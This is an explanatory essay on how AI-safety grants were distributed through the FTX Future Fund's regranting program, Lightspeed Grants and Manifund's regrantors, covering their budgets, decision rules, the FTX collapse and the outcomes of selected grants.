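The FTX Future Fund, which opened in February 2022, gave people budgets to find and fund projects on their own, whereas SFF's recommenders all worked from one list of applicants and met to debate it. The fund was part of the FTX Foundation, the charitable arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and most of its money came from FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried. According to Blockworks' *FTX Launches Philanthropic Fund With Plans To Deploy at Least $100M*, the fund planned to give away between $100 million and $1 billion in its first year. Even the lower figure was more than five times what SFF's two rounds paid out in 2022. The fund supported anything that might improve humanity's long-term prospects, so its money went to pandemic prevention, forecasting, economic growth and the effective altruism movement as well as AI safety.

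### How the program worked

The FTX Future Fund (2022) announced its regranting program with a first cohort of 21 people. Each had a budget, typically between $250,000 and a few million dollars, that expired after about six months. Regrantors worked part-time and were not employees of the fund. They came up with their own ideas, dealt with the grantees and were responsible for the quality of their work. The fund's staff reviewed each recommended grant and, if they approved it, sent the money.

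The fund's staff believed that large funders do not always hear about the best opportunities, so they looked for regrantors who had expertise, varied contacts and ideas the fund would probably miss. They tended to favor people who did not already have easy access to money, and warned that many of the effective altruists they most admired would get no budget. They invited the first 21 regrantors themselves, then let anyone apply or suggest someone else for the next group.

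The fund paid regrantors based on how many grants they made, how good those grants were, and, in part, whether it later gave its own money to projects they had started. This rewarded them for spotting projects early, but also for choosing projects the staff would eventually like, which was in some tension with the aim of finding projects the staff would miss.

The fund made the final decision on each recommendation. Staff screened for possible harm, conflicts of interest and fit with the fund's charitable purpose and tax status. They said they were less likely to approve grants to organizations that effective altruist funders already commonly supported, because they mainly wanted to fund new things.

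In early April the fund expanded the program to more than 100 regrantors, some with budgets as small as $100,000, and set aside over $100 million for them. It added more than 50 "grant recommenders", who had no budget but could send in suggestions that the staff treated with some deference. The staff assigned people to the two roles partly at random, because they wanted to try several versions of the program and thought random assignment would cause less resentment over who got what.

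### Regranting beside an open call and staff grants

In June the FTX Future Fund (2022) published figures for its first four months. They are unusually informative because the same staff had used three methods at once with the same donor's money: regranting, a three-week open call to which anyone could apply, and grants to projects the staff came across themselves. The averages in the table are calculated from the fund's totals.

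| | Regranting | Open call | Staff-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grants and investments | 168 | 69 | 25 |
| Total | $31M | $27M | $73M |
| Average | $185,000 | $390,000 | $2.9M |
| Under $50,000 | 110 | 6 | 3 |
| $500,000 or more | 11 ($23M) | 14 ($15M) | 16 ($71M) |
| For AI | 60 ($11M) | 15 ($5M) | 1 ($5M) |

The staff were most excited about regranting. They thought they would not otherwise have known about most of the regrants, and that these were about as good as the fund's other grants. They usually decided on a recommendation within 72 hours, and spent less than half as much time per dollar granted as in the open call. That comparison leaves out the regrantors' hours, which the fund also paid for, so regranting saved staff time but did not necessarily cost less overall.

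The open call drew over 1,700 applications, of which the staff funded 4%. Reviewing them took about twice as long as the staff had hoped, mostly because of borderline cases. They had wanted to attract startup founders from outside the field, but most of the applications that interested them came from effective altruists or people already working on the same problems. Commenters doubted that the call was a fair test. One asked whether three weeks was long enough for an outsider with a job to work out a fundable plan. Another, who followed Bankman-Fried on Twitter, had not heard of the fund until mid-April, after the call had closed. The staff decided against holding another open call in the next few months.

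Staff-led grants made up more than half the money. The largest included $15 million to Longview Philanthropy, about $14 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism and $2 million to Lightcone Infrastructure. The staff had expected these grants to be good but thought other funders would have paid for most of the best ones anyway, and they saw no reason to change their minds. They found this overlap unsurprising because team member Nick Beckstead had done similar work at Open Philanthropy. Staff-led grantmaking was the part of the fund's work that most closely duplicated the dominant funder's.

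Although there were more than 100 regrantors, the staff had decided where about 76% of the money went by June, through the open call and their own grants. If the staff count as one decider, the effective number of deciders was at most 1.7, even if every regrant came from a different person. More than half of the regrantors had made no grants yet, and 11 of the 168 regrants accounted for about three quarters of the dollars regranted. Regrantors still had some $70 million to spend. If they had spent it all and the staff had spent nothing more, the maximum effective number would have risen to about 4.

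The staff also estimated that about 80% of the money regrantors spent went to grants the staff would probably have been happy to make without deferring to anyone. Since the staff hadn't known about most of these projects, regrantors seem to have helped mainly by finding them, and much less often by getting the staff to accept something they would have turned down. The program therefore did well at finding good projects that a single funder wouldn't hear about, but only about a fifth of the regranted money, or $6 million, went to work that one funder's taste might have ruled out.

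The program's designers made these judgments only months into it. One commenter suggested firmer tests, such as using the random assignment to learn which kinds of grantmaker made better grants, or comparing projects just above and below the cutoff. Either test would have meant going back to the projects a few years later, but the fund lasted less than nine months.

### Where the AI money went

Regrantors put about 35% of their money into AI, compared with 7% for staff-led grants, and made 60 of the fund's 76 AI grants. One possible reason is that much of AI safety consisted of individuals who needed a year's salary, and a small staff with a large budget has the least time for such small grants.

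Most of the AI regrants that the fund described, by number, went to people new to the field. Regrantors funded summer research by more than 20 university students, mainly on AI safety, at $3,000 to $20,000 each. Andi Peng received $42,600 for salary and computing costs to work on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend), and Thomas Kwa received $37,500 for AI safety research. The ML Safety Scholars Program received up to $490,000 to teach up to 100 students machine learning and safety for nine weeks.

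Regrantors also funded prizes to attract machine learning researchers who did not necessarily think of themselves as working on safety. A $50,000 grant paid for a contest to detect "trojans", hidden flaws that make a neural network suddenly behave differently under certain conditions. A $30,000 grant funded prizes for papers on adversarial robustness, meaning how well a system withstands inputs designed to fool it.

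The largest AI regrant, $5 million, went to Ought, a known organization, to build Elicit, a research assistant that uses language models. Ought hoped to show that people can supervise AI by checking the steps of its work rather than only its final answer. *Ought — General Support (2020)* records an earlier grant from Open Philanthropy, the dominant funder, which Ought intended to use to support up to four more employees. AI Impacts, another established group, got up to $250,000 to repeat its 2016 survey of when AI researchers expected machines to outperform people. The Federation of American Scientists, which was well established but more in policy than in AI safety, received $1 million for three years of work on skilled immigration and AI policy.

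Who benefited therefore depends on whether one counts grants or dollars. Ought received nearly half of the $11 million that regrantors gave to AI. Twenty student grants at the maximum of $20,000 would have totaled $400,000, or 8% of what Ought received.

The open call reached newcomers too. Lionel Levine, a mathematics professor at Cornell, received $1.5 million for himself, students and collaborators to work on alignment theory. The staff singled out his proposal as an AI application they might not have considered without the call. A regrantor who did not know Levine would have had no reason to approach him.

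The fund's best evidence that a regrantor changed what someone did is a biosecurity grant. A regrantor read a paper on the Biological Weapons Convention by Braden Leach, a law student at Berkeley, and offered to fund him to work on biosecurity policy full-time. The staff approved the $175,000 grant within 24 hours, in time for Leach to turn down an offer from a law firm. The account comes from the fund, which was proud of the grant, but it supports the claim with the necessary details, since nobody else was about to fund Leach and he had another job offer and a deadline.

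### One mistaken regrantor out of twenty

Like a field with many funders, regranting is exposed to the unilateralist's curse, because it increases the number of people who can act alone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, gave the problem its standard form. If each of $N$ people has an independent probability $p$ of wrongly backing a harmful project, the probability that at least one does is

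$$P = 1 - (1 - p)^N.$$

If each of 20 regrantors has an independent 5% chance of error, the chance that at least one errs is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or about 64%. With 100 regrantors it is over 99%. This is true even though nobody in the model is selfish, careless or biased toward action, and the average of their estimates would usually be close to the truth.

These numbers overstate the danger from real regrantors because they assume that every regrantor considers every project. If each of the 20 has only a one-in-five chance of hearing about the harmful project, the chance that any of them funds it falls to 18%. This was one argument for keeping the fund's list of regrantors private. A commenter on the June update wrote that a public list would be easy to game and would leave the program vulnerable to a single regrantor funding something harmful. With the list, a founder could ask regrantors one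 after another until someone agreed.

Other commenters disagreed about the drawbacks of keeping regrantors' names private. One feared that publicly named regrantors would have to treat every new acquaintance as a possible applicant, and reported that a former grantmaker had left partly because of the flattery. The commenter acknowledged that privacy can encourage nepotism, and asked how the fund would find people outside its networks now that the open call, which had balanced the private list, was over. Manifund, which credits the fund with pioneering regranting, publishes its regrantors' names.

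The fund's main protection was its veto. Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies for the unilateralist's curse, including sharing information before anyone acts, holding a vote, and giving one party the authority to decide. SFF's meetings are close to the first remedy, and the Future Fund's screening was close to the last. A harmful project would be funded only if both a regrantor and the staff made a mistake. If the staff also missed 5% of harmful projects, the 64% risk would fall to about 3%, lower than with a single funder and no regrantors. If they missed half, because they had only 72 hours and tended to defer, it would be 32%.

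A veto can also stop good projects. Bostrom and colleagues note that the curse applies in reverse when one person can block something. Suppose each regrantor, and the staff as a group, have an independent 20% chance of seeing the merit of an unusual project. At least one of 20 regrantors will then see it 99% of the time. But if the staff approve only what they find promising, the project's chances fall back to about 20%, the same as without regrantors. The veto therefore preserves the benefit of regranting only if the staff judge whether a grant could do harm and leave its merit to the regrantor.

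The staff said they screened mainly for harm. They estimated that a fifth of the money went to grants they might not have made themselves, which suggests that they largely kept to this. They reported blocking a few grants that looked harmful, and admitted that they had probably blocked some worthwhile ones when they were unsure.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* replies to the original paper using one of its concessions, that unilateral action may have done more good than harm in history. The original paper's example is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers although most colleagues with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. But the original paper also argues that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that the curse could still exist in a world that was otherwise too timid. The reply seems right for most of the regrants here, since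 a student's summer stipend can do little harm and a mistake would probably have wasted a few thousand dollars. It is less convincing for larger grants that start organizations or try to influence policy.

### The collapse

The fund's checks on its grantmaking did not extend to its donor. In November 2022 customers rushed to withdraw their money from FTX, which had already spent, invested or given away much of it. Fortune's *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (2022) reported that the fund's staff resigned on November 10. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues wrote in their resignation statement that the fund would probably be unable to honor many of its grant commitments. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later.

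Bloomberg's *Sam Bankman-Fried’s Red Flags Were Seen in All Corners of His Empire* reported that some $90 million in promised money would never arrive, citing an unnamed person familiar with the matter. The fund's published grants are therefore a better record of its choices than of its payments. At least two organizations had also turned down its money. Our World in Data, which publishes research and statistics on global problems, declined $7.5 million after checking the offer, and MITRE, a nonprofit research organization, declined $485,000 for work on bioweapons. Neither would explain why.

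The collapse ended any prospect of new budgets for regrantors. In June the staff had guessed that the program should probably continue in some form after the trial ended in the autumn. Regrantors presumably also lost any pay that depended on the fund's later support for their projects.

The program had spread decisions among more people than any earlier one in the field, but the money came from one source. Besides Bankman-Fried, the foundation's main donors were Caroline Ellison, Gary Wang and Nishad Singh, all senior figures at FTX or at Alameda Research, the trading firm he also owned. The four were in practice one donor, because the same bankruptcy ended all their giving at once. For most of 2022, AI safety projects had a second very large funder and depended less on Open Philanthropy, which was a cautious foundation. Projects that relied on the new funder instead depended on a company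 whose condition they had no way to check.

Some grantees had taken the money because it did not come from Open Philanthropy. In the comments on the resignation statement, Habryka wrote that he had expected FTX's money to leave Lightcone freer to pursue its own aims, and had thought that taking it would leave other funders with more to spend elsewhere. He accepted it although he had been warning people that Bankman-Fried had a reputation for dishonesty, and he went to a different funder for a property loan to avoid a longer tie to FTX. In the same thread, a commenter from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, wrote that the institute had often criticized Open Philanthropy in public and that they did not think this had hurt its chances of further grants. But a new applicant may have more to fear from offending a dominant funder than an institute that prominent.

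News reports on the grantees did not separate regrants from the fund's other grants. *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment* (Howcroft, 2023) describes the most detailed case. Korbinian Kettnaker began a doctorate in the philosophy of computer science at Cambridge in October 2022. The fund had promised him $158,000 for fees and living costs, but the money had not arrived when FTX failed. His college gave him until January 31 to find another source, and when he couldn't, he suspended his studies and left the next day.

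People who had already received their money worried that they would have to return it. Under US bankruptcy law, a failed company's estate (its remaining assets and the people managing them for creditors) can try to recover payments made in the 90 days before the company filed. For FTX that window began in mid-August, after most of the grants in the June update. Claims over transfers that defraud creditors can reach back two years, which covered the fund's whole life. In February 2023 the estate asked everyone who had received payments from the bankrupt companies to return them by the end of the month and threatened lawsuits. A lawyer told Howcroft that about a dozen people with grants of $100,000 to $2 million had contacted him, and that none of those he had spoken to had received a formal demand.

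Bloomberg reported that 1Day Sooner, a pandemic preparedness charity, was holding a $350,000 grant from August unspent. It had already spent an earlier $25,000, which came from North Dimension, one of the companies in the FTX bankruptcy.

The estate mostly pursued larger recipients. PYMNTS's *FTX Seeks Answers on Sam Bankman-Fried’s Payment to AI Nonprofit* reported that in October 2023 the estate asked the court for information about $6.5 million that had gone to the Center for AI Safety. The estate also settled with Effective Ventures, the charity that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism. A commenter on *habryka’s quick takes*, a forum thread, pointed out that, according to the settlement papers, it would be uneconomical to sue many of the smaller recipients of that charity's onward grants. Suing over most regrants would probably have been uneconomical too, since 110 of the 168 in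 the June update were under $50,000.

Grantees also disagreed about whether they could recover money they returned. In *Organizations that return FTX funds may be eligible to*, an anonymous member of an organization that the estate's lawyers had contacted argued that a charity might become a creditor for the amount it gave back. Under the bankruptcy plan, that class of creditors was expected to be repaid in full or better, so the charity could eventually recover everything. The writer was not a lawyer and relied partly on a chatbot's explanation. A commenter replied that a donor gets nothing of value in exchange for a gift, which could rule out such a claim.

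The threat of lawsuits from the FTX estate largely expired in November 2024. According to *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired*, the estate apparently did not extend its two-year deadline, so US grantees whom it had not sued by then, and who had not agreed to give it more time, should be safe. One grantee in New Zealand planned to wait out that country's six-year limit to be certain. Another grantee, whose grant was too small to be worth a lawsuit, gave all of it to GiveWell's recommended charities and GiveDirectly.

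## Lightspeed Grants, 2023

FTX's collapse removed the field's second large funder just before public interest in the risks of advanced AI rose sharply. Lightcone Infrastructure, which had relied heavily on FTX's money in 2022, started its own grant program in June 2023. In *Launching Lightspeed Grants (Apply by July 6th)*, Habryka (2023) announced a $5 million round and said more money would probably follow in later rounds. Applicants could ask for between $5,000 and $5 million. The round covered AI risk, engineered pathogens, better reasoning by powerful decision-makers, and research that might change people's views about the long-term future.

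### A faster round for applicants and donors

Habryka had made grants for more than five years at the Long-Term Future Fund and SFF. He thought both could treat applicants better, because forms were too complicated and answers could take months. Donors also played what he called "donor-chicken", in which each waits to see whether another will fund an organization first. He thought the delays were especially hard on small experiments, because a founder might wait months to try an idea and months more to continue if it worked.

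Lightspeed's application was meant to take one to two hours, and Lightcone promised a decision within 60 days. Individuals could apply, and so could projects without a charity to host them. Hack Club Bank, which receives money for projects that are not charities, could act as the legal host if a grant needed one, whereas SFF applicants had to find their own.

About five evaluators judged the applications, as recommenders do at SFF. Lightcone and the donors chose them for good general reasoning and for networks that included applicants or their references. Such networks make it easier to decide quickly, but they also favor people the evaluators already know.

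Lightspeed used a version of the S-process with a different rule for when evaluators choose the same organization. The program first works out what each evaluator would fund alone. If four evaluators each give the same organization $1,000, the organization gets $1,000 and each evaluator gets $750 back to spend on their next choice. It repeats this until the refunds are close to zero. Splitting the cost equally is fairer than SFF's rule, under which the most enthusiastic recommender paid, though an evaluator could still save money by hiding their interest.

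Applicants who needed a quick decision could request a "venture grant" and an answer within 14 days. For this round, the people who made SFF's Speculation Grants funded these requests from their existing balances. More than 200 applicants requested one. On July 29 Lightcone told those still waiting that the period for fast grants had ended and that it expected to send final decisions on August 14, 39 days after applications closed. One commenter later wrote that the decisions had taken much longer than expected but were still fairly quick, and praised Lightcone for giving a clear date. Habryka replied that Lightcone had kept to its dates or missed them by a week or two.

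Habryka also wanted to make giving easier for donors without their own foundation. He thought such donors could fund friends and acquaintances, hire staff, or give to a fund and learn little about where the money went. Lightspeed let donors read the applications, choose which evaluators to trust or bring their own, and withdraw after seeing the evaluations. He later wrote that attracting donors besides Tallinn was his main reason for building it.

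### Competition for the same donor's money

Soon after the launch, Ian David Moss asked on the forum how Lightspeed differed from SFF, since the only clear difference he could see was speed. Tallinn was the main donor to both. Both also used about five or six evaluators and an app that Lightcone had built, and SFF's Speculation Grantors were handling Lightspeed's urgent requests.

Habryka agreed that Lightspeed was a kind of spinoff and described it as a way to create more competition between methods of distributing money for Tallinn and other donors. None of its evaluators had served in SFF's previous round or would serve in the next one, so he thought applying to both made a real difference to an applicant's chances. He expected the two programs to diverge much more in later rounds.

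This competition can improve a donor's choices even if it brings in no new money. If two groups assess the same applicants separately, the donor can compare their judgments, and an applicant whom one group misunderstands gets a second chance. But both groups work for the donor, who can close either program or ignore its advice. Lightspeed could therefore make applicants less dependent on one panel of recommenders, but it could make them less dependent on Tallinn only if other donors joined.

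### More good applications than money

Lightspeed received about 600 requests, which totaled about $150 million at the standard amounts and about $350 million at the largest amounts applicants said they could use. Habryka estimated that $15–20 million of this met the bar he had used at SFF and the Long-Term Future Fund, and that with more time he would have found another $5–10 million. He expected the round to pay out only $5–10 million.

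His estimate reflects one evaluator's taste, and he was looking for more donors at the time, but other evidence also suggests that money was short. Asya Bergal, who chaired the Long-Term Future Fund, reported that the fund had put on hold roughly the weakest 40% of grants that met its bar because it did not know how much money it would have. Lightspeed's evaluators were turning down applications that at least one of them wanted to fund, so the choice of evaluators mattered more than in SFF's well-funded 2021 round.

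Lightspeed eventually recommended $9.62 million in 95 grants, about 6% of the standard requests and between half and two-thirds of what Habryka had initially thought worth funding. In the list that the Survival and Flourishing Fund published for both programs, Lightspeed's first tranche was about $5.67 million for 68 projects. The second was about $3.95 million, which increased 51 of those grants and added 27 new ones. Habryka later wrote that more money had arrived after the first decisions and that Lightcone had reversed some rejections, which probably explains most of the 27.

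Four of Lightspeed's second-tranche recommendations, totaling about $451,000, did not increase what the grantees received. Each grantee already had a Speculation Grant larger than the combined recommendations of SFF's round and Lightspeed's second tranche, so the early grant replaced both. The largest of the four was $297,818 for the ML Alignment Theory Scholars program (MATS), which trains new researchers and had already received $885,000. The others were $76,000 for Wytham Abbey, a conference venue near Oxford, $55,000 for the research group Orthogonal and $22,125 for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. Orthogonal kept both its first-tranche grant of $438,000 and its $275,000 Speculation Grant. Lightspeed's recommendations therefore added about $9.17 million.

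### Individuals, protesters and a lawsuit

SFF ran its own round at the same time, so the two rounds can be compared directly using their joint list. The medians and counts below are calculated from that list, with each SFF project's grants from different donors added together.

| | Lightspeed | SFF, second half of 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Deciders | about 5 | 6 |
| Recommended | $9.62M | $9.16M |
| Projects | 95 | 34 |
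| Median recommendation | $55,000 | $188,000 |
| Projects labeled with a person's name | 52 | 1 |

The 52 projects received $3.9 million, or 41% of Lightspeed's money. Most were for research, such as $60,000 for Farnik's work on interpretability (understanding what happens inside a neural network) and $100,400 for Jha's research on agent foundations, a subject that mostly fell below Open Philanthropy's funding bar. A few of the people named lead larger efforts rather than working alone, including Campos, whose Safer AI Project received $325,800.

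Lightspeed also funded work that was more confrontational than most of what SFF had funded. Schnabel's project on AI safety litigation received $404,200, the third-largest grant in the round. PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the development of the most powerful AI systems, received $20,000. Elmore received $88,900 for a movement to win a moratorium on AI development, and Colbourn received $30,000 for a similar project. Protest campaigns like these would have struggled under the incentives Mowshowitz saw at SFF in 2021, but these three grants total $138,900, or 1.4% of the round.

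For 68 of the 95 grants, the list gives only a placeholder in which Lightspeed promised to announce the purpose. Outsiders can learn from the list that Lightspeed supported AI safety litigation, but not whom the project meant to sue or why the evaluators valued it above almost everything else. Some of the money went to causes other than AI safety, including $60,000 for a project on vegan nutrition.

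Much of the rest went to familiar grantees. Habryka's launch post listed seven past grants as examples of what he wanted to fund. Four of those grantees also appear to be in the 2023 list: the podcaster Daniel Filan, MATS, the video maker Robert Miles and the research group FAR AI, which received $472,577. Three teams at the Centre for Effective Altruism received $405,000 in total, all from the second tranche.

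Lightspeed turned down one attempt to spread funding decisions among more people. Austin Chen applied on behalf of Manifund for money to give budgets to between five and 20 "offbeat individuals", some with no connection to effective altruism. He complained that the movement's funding was too centralized, but acknowledged that the request might be outside Lightspeed's scope. Manifund does not appear among the 95 grants.

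### The same donor behind both rounds

Tallinn was the largest donor to both rounds. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) listed all of Lightspeed's recommendations under his name. The only other donor on the joint list was the Future of Life Institute, which gave about $1.55 million to four organizations through SFF. Tallinn therefore supplied 92% of the $18.78 million recommended in the two rounds, the same share as in SFF's first seven rounds. Lightspeed does not seem to have brought in a substantial new donor, although that had been Habryka's main aim.

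More people decided where Tallinn's money went. If all the evaluators and recommenders had equal budgets within their rounds, the effective number of deciders rose from six to about 11. That made little difference to the field as a whole. McAleese's 2023 totals for Open Philanthropy, SFF and the Long-Term Future Fund give an effective number of 2.8 deciders if six people with equal budgets had controlled all of SFF's money, and 2.9 if 11 had.

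The two groups also chose many of the same large grantees. Eleven of SFF's 34 projects also had Lightspeed recommendations, including two young research groups, Apollo Research and Timaeus. Those 11 received $5.1 million, or 56% of the money in SFF's round. The overlap might have been larger if the rounds had been independent. SFF's organizers knew that the two programs had similar donors and applicants, so they fixed Lightspeed's amounts first and entered them into SFF's calculation to avoid overfunding anyone. SFF's recommenders therefore saw less need to fund applicants with Lightspeed grants.

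The other 84 Lightspeed projects got no recommendation from SFF's round. This is the best evidence that Lightspeed reached people whom SFF would have missed, but it is weakened by the possibility that some never applied to SFF and others already had enough money from Lightspeed when SFF's recommenders reached them. For the individuals, ineligibility is a more convincing explanation, since SFF paid only charities. Lightspeed's simpler application and willingness to pay people directly probably mattered more to them than which five people judged the round.

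The joint list also includes one grant that lets us compare the donor's own judgment with the recommenders'. Before SFF's round ended, Tallinn gave $1 million on his own initiative to Max Tegmark's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. SFF's process later arrived at $223,000.

### Why Lightcone did not repeat it

Lightcone did not hold a second Lightspeed round, and Habryka cited the cost of running one as a main reason. The first round's evaluators received $20,000 each, and the round took about eight months of Lightcone's staff time, much of it Habryka's. He thought Lightcone would need roughly $500,000 a year to continue. That is about 5% of what the round recommended, which is low for a grant program, but the grant money did not cover it.

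Lightcone was short of money itself. A week after Lightspeed opened to applicants, Habryka asked donors to support the organization, which was also renovating a campus in Berkeley (*Lightcone Infrastructure/LessWrong is looking for funding*, 2023). He later wrote that Open Philanthropy had refused to pay for anything except LessWrong. By his account, its staff told him this after six months of delays and without asking what Lightspeed would cost, so he suspected they had never seriously considered funding it.

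The grant records mostly support Habryka's account. Good Ventures' *Lightcone Infrastructure* (2023) dates the award to October 2023, when Lightspeed was still the newest of Lightcone's programs. According to Open Philanthropy's *Lightcone Infrastructure General Support 2023* (2023), $2.59 million of the $2.96 million was for LessWrong and exploratory work on new projects, and the remaining $370,000 was an "exit grant" for Lightcone's other work. Because the grant also covered new projects, the restriction was a little looser than he remembered, but an exit grant clearly signals that a funder intends to stop funding the work.

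In 2024, Moskovitz replied to Habryka's account, saying he was sorry if Open Philanthropy's staff had discouraged Habryka from diversifying the field's funding. He accepted a good deal of responsibility for the lost time and wrote that when FTX appeared, he had felt the field was getting the variety of donors it needed.

Habryka's other reason was that the FTX estate was suing Lightcone over money Lightcone had received in 2022. He wrote that this did not combine well with distributing millions of dollars. He remained interested in reviving Lightspeed but was unsure that Lightcone could sustain it.

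## Manifund's first regrantors, 2023–2024

Lightspeed did not fund Austin Chen's plan to give budgets to "offbeat individuals", but Manifund already had another donor for regranting, whom it had met in May 2023. The donor liked the FTX Future Fund's program and wanted to fund their own regrantors. Manifund launched with 14 regrantors, who had budgets of $50,000 to $400,000 each and about $2 million in total to give away over six months. The program revived the Future Fund's idea on a small scale, with the main difference that Manifund published nearly everything.

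### Who paid and who chose

When someone emailed to ask whether FTX money funded the budgets, Manifold for Charity, the nonprofit that runs Manifund, listed its three main donations: $1.5 million from an anonymous donor, about $400,000 from SFF for any purpose, and $500,000 from the FTX Future Fund for prediction markets that benefit charities. Manifund intended to pay for regrants with the anonymous donor's money and SFF's. It had spent about $120,000 of the FTX money on the prediction markets and called the ethical questions about the rest "somewhat thorny". It hoped to avoid them by raising money elsewhere, but did not rule out using the remainder for something else. Manifold Markets, the prediction-market company that Chen co-founded, had separately received a $1 million investment through a Future Fund regrantor, and Alameda had received shares in return.

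Open Philanthropy was not among the three donors. SFF's money came mostly from Tallinn, so he probably paid indirectly for the smaller budgets.

It is less clear who funded the 2024 budgets, because neither of Manifund's later retrospectives names the donors. In September 2023, the anonymous donor thought the regrants were somewhat better than expected and was open to renewing the program, according to Manifund's review of 2023. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* counts $5.1 million in regrants to date, $2.0 million of it from the 2025 program. Regrantors gave about $1.9 million in 2023, which leaves roughly $1.2 million in regrants for 2024 and the first months of 2025.

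The donor nominated five regrantors, who shared $1.4 million. They included Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic; Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Adam Gleave, who runs the research group FAR AI and had helped manage the Long-Term Future Fund; and Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at the FTX Future Fund. Manifund chose 11 others, who shared $400,000. It described this as "hits-based delegating", a bet on a wide variety of people, many with little or no grantmaking experience.

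The donor's five regrantors held 78% of the money. If budgets were equal among those five and among the other 11, the 16 regrantors amounted to about eight effective deciders. Their total was small relative to the field, so adding them to McAleese's 2023 figures raises the field's effective number of deciders only from 2.9 to 3.0.

Commenters on the launch post questioned the selection and range of regrantors. One objected that Manifund's two staff members, Chen and Rachel Weinberg, who are married, each had a $50,000 budget. Chen answered that they needed to make real grants to improve the website, and that the main donor knew about the budgets. Weinberg agreed that it looked bad and said she was not qualified to be a grantmaker in any other setting, but thought her grants were better than leaving the money in a bank account. Another commenter suggested that $10,000 would have been enough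 to test the site.

Another commenter argued that regranting finds unusual projects only if the regrantors have different networks, and that Manifund's regrantors mostly did not. Chen and Weinberg largely agreed. Weinberg was disappointed to have so few regrantors from Britain, and Chen wrote that the group was extremely centered on the San Francisco Bay Area. One regrantor replied that living in Latin America had almost no effect on what he funded, which suggests that choosing regrantors by location would not have been enough.

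The well-known regrantors were less active. Manifund said this was because they are busy and $400,000 is too little to justify much of their time. Hubinger was the exception, with nine grants. Until the last weeks of the year, much of the larger pool looked likely to go unspent. Then Hendrycks, Hubinger and Gleave recommended more in grants than the pool had left, so Manifund turned down two it would otherwise have approved. It rated the smaller regrantors slightly higher (8 out of 10, against 7), although it was rating its own program.

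Manifund had also hoped that individuals would add to the regrantors' budgets, but very few did. About 40 people gave $95,000 through the site in 2023, mostly to particular projects. So Manifund let more people decide how one donor's money was spent, but it attracted few new donors to regranting.

### From proposal to payment

Someone looking for money could post a proposal on Manifund's website, where any regrantor or member of the public could fund it, or a regrantor could ask someone to post one. Timaeus's first application, which is typical, sets out the aims of a six-month research project, the team's record, how the work could do harm, and what other funding the team had sought.

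The regrantor then published the main points in favor, their reservations, how they settled on the amount, and any conflicts of interest, each under a fixed heading. In one write-up, a regrantor said they were skeptical of independent alignment research without a mentor, but trusted this applicant's record and a recommendation from someone they knew. They would have paid the full amount but were running out of money, so they asked others to make up the difference. Ryan Kidd, a co-director of the training program MATS, listed his positions at several organizations in one conflict-of-interest statement and paid for only part of the project, partly to reduce the conflict.

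Manifund's staff checked that grants were legal, genuine and consistent with the nonprofit's mission. Manifund may veto a grant for any reason, though it expects to defer to the regrantor in most cases. Regrantors may fund projects they advise, but staff hold those grants to a stricter standard, and regrantors generally may not pay their own salaries. After approval, the money went into the recipient's Manifund account, and the recipient could withdraw it.

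At launch, Manifund expected the process to take less than two weeks after a first conversation. Manifund (2025) reports that by 2025 it could, when necessary, get money into a grantee's bank account less than a week after the regrantor's recommendation. The FTX Future Fund's staff had usually decided within 72 hours, not including the time to pay the grantee.

Manifund's regrantors were volunteers, whereas the Future Fund had paid its own. Chen thought it was hard to pay regrantors without creating bad incentives, and suspected the Future Fund had created some. Publicity provided some of the incentive that pay might have. Joel Becker, a regrantor with one of the smaller budgets, wrote in *Some fun lessons I learned as a junior regrantor* that the role made him question his judgment more than his earlier donations had. He felt responsible for whether projects happened, he did not want to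 look foolish in front of his peers, and he had to choose among projects that nobody had yet endorsed.

Fear of looking foolish could also make a regrantor avoid an odd project. Publicity reduced applicants' privacy too, and a commenter pointed out that someone with an unusual name gives up more than a John Smith, since anyone can search for the name and find the grant. Manifund advised people with sensitive projects to apply to the Long-Term Future Fund, SFF or Open Philanthropy.

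### What became of the early grants

Manifund (2026) lists its greatest successes in a fundraising post for the next round. It had asked Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to rank its past regrants with hindsight, and it kept six of Claude's top eight entries, one of which combines two grants.

| Grantee | Regrant | Regrantors | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timaeus | $143,000, August 2023 | Hubinger, Kidd, Weinberg, Abramovitch | Grew into a research group and merged into Resolution in 2026 |
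| Neuronpedia | $2,500, July 2023 | Chen | Became a public tool for studying the insides of neural networks, which Google DeepMind and Anthropic use |
| Joseph Bloom | $25,000, July 2023 | Abramovitch | Released the software library SAE Lens and now leads work on model transparency at the UK's AI Security Institute |
| Rob Long | $7,200, October 2023 | Becker | Founded Eleos AI, which has raised over $2 million |
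| WMDP benchmark | $190,000, January 2024 | Hendrycks | Became a standard test of hazardous knowledge in AI models |
| ChinaTalk | $38,000, 2023–2024 | Becker, Hubinger | Grew from a part-time newsletter to five full-time staff |
| Apollo Research | $335,000, August–December 2023 | Hume, Hubinger, Abramovitch | Grew from eight people to about forty |

The seven grants total about $741,000, or 24% of what regrantors gave before the 2025 program. Manifund argues that a few very successful grants can justify all the others because they produce most of the value of early giving. That is reasonable, but the outcomes of the other three quarters of the money are mostly unknown. The list omits the largest grant by a single regrantor in 2023, $400,000 from Aschenbrenner for computing costs on research that Ethan Perez supervised.

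The best evidence that regrantors found people whom other funders had missed comes from some of the smallest grants. Long studies whether AI systems could be conscious. Becker found it "preposterous" that one of the leading experts on the question was unsure whether to ask AI companies for a desk and access to their models. He paid for five weeks of Long's time so that Long could do research instead of applying for jobs. Eleos later carried out welfare evaluations of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, the first that a developer had officially commissioned for a leading AI model. Its funders include Macroscopic and Longview. Good Ventures dropped several subjects in 2024, including Long's, digital minds.

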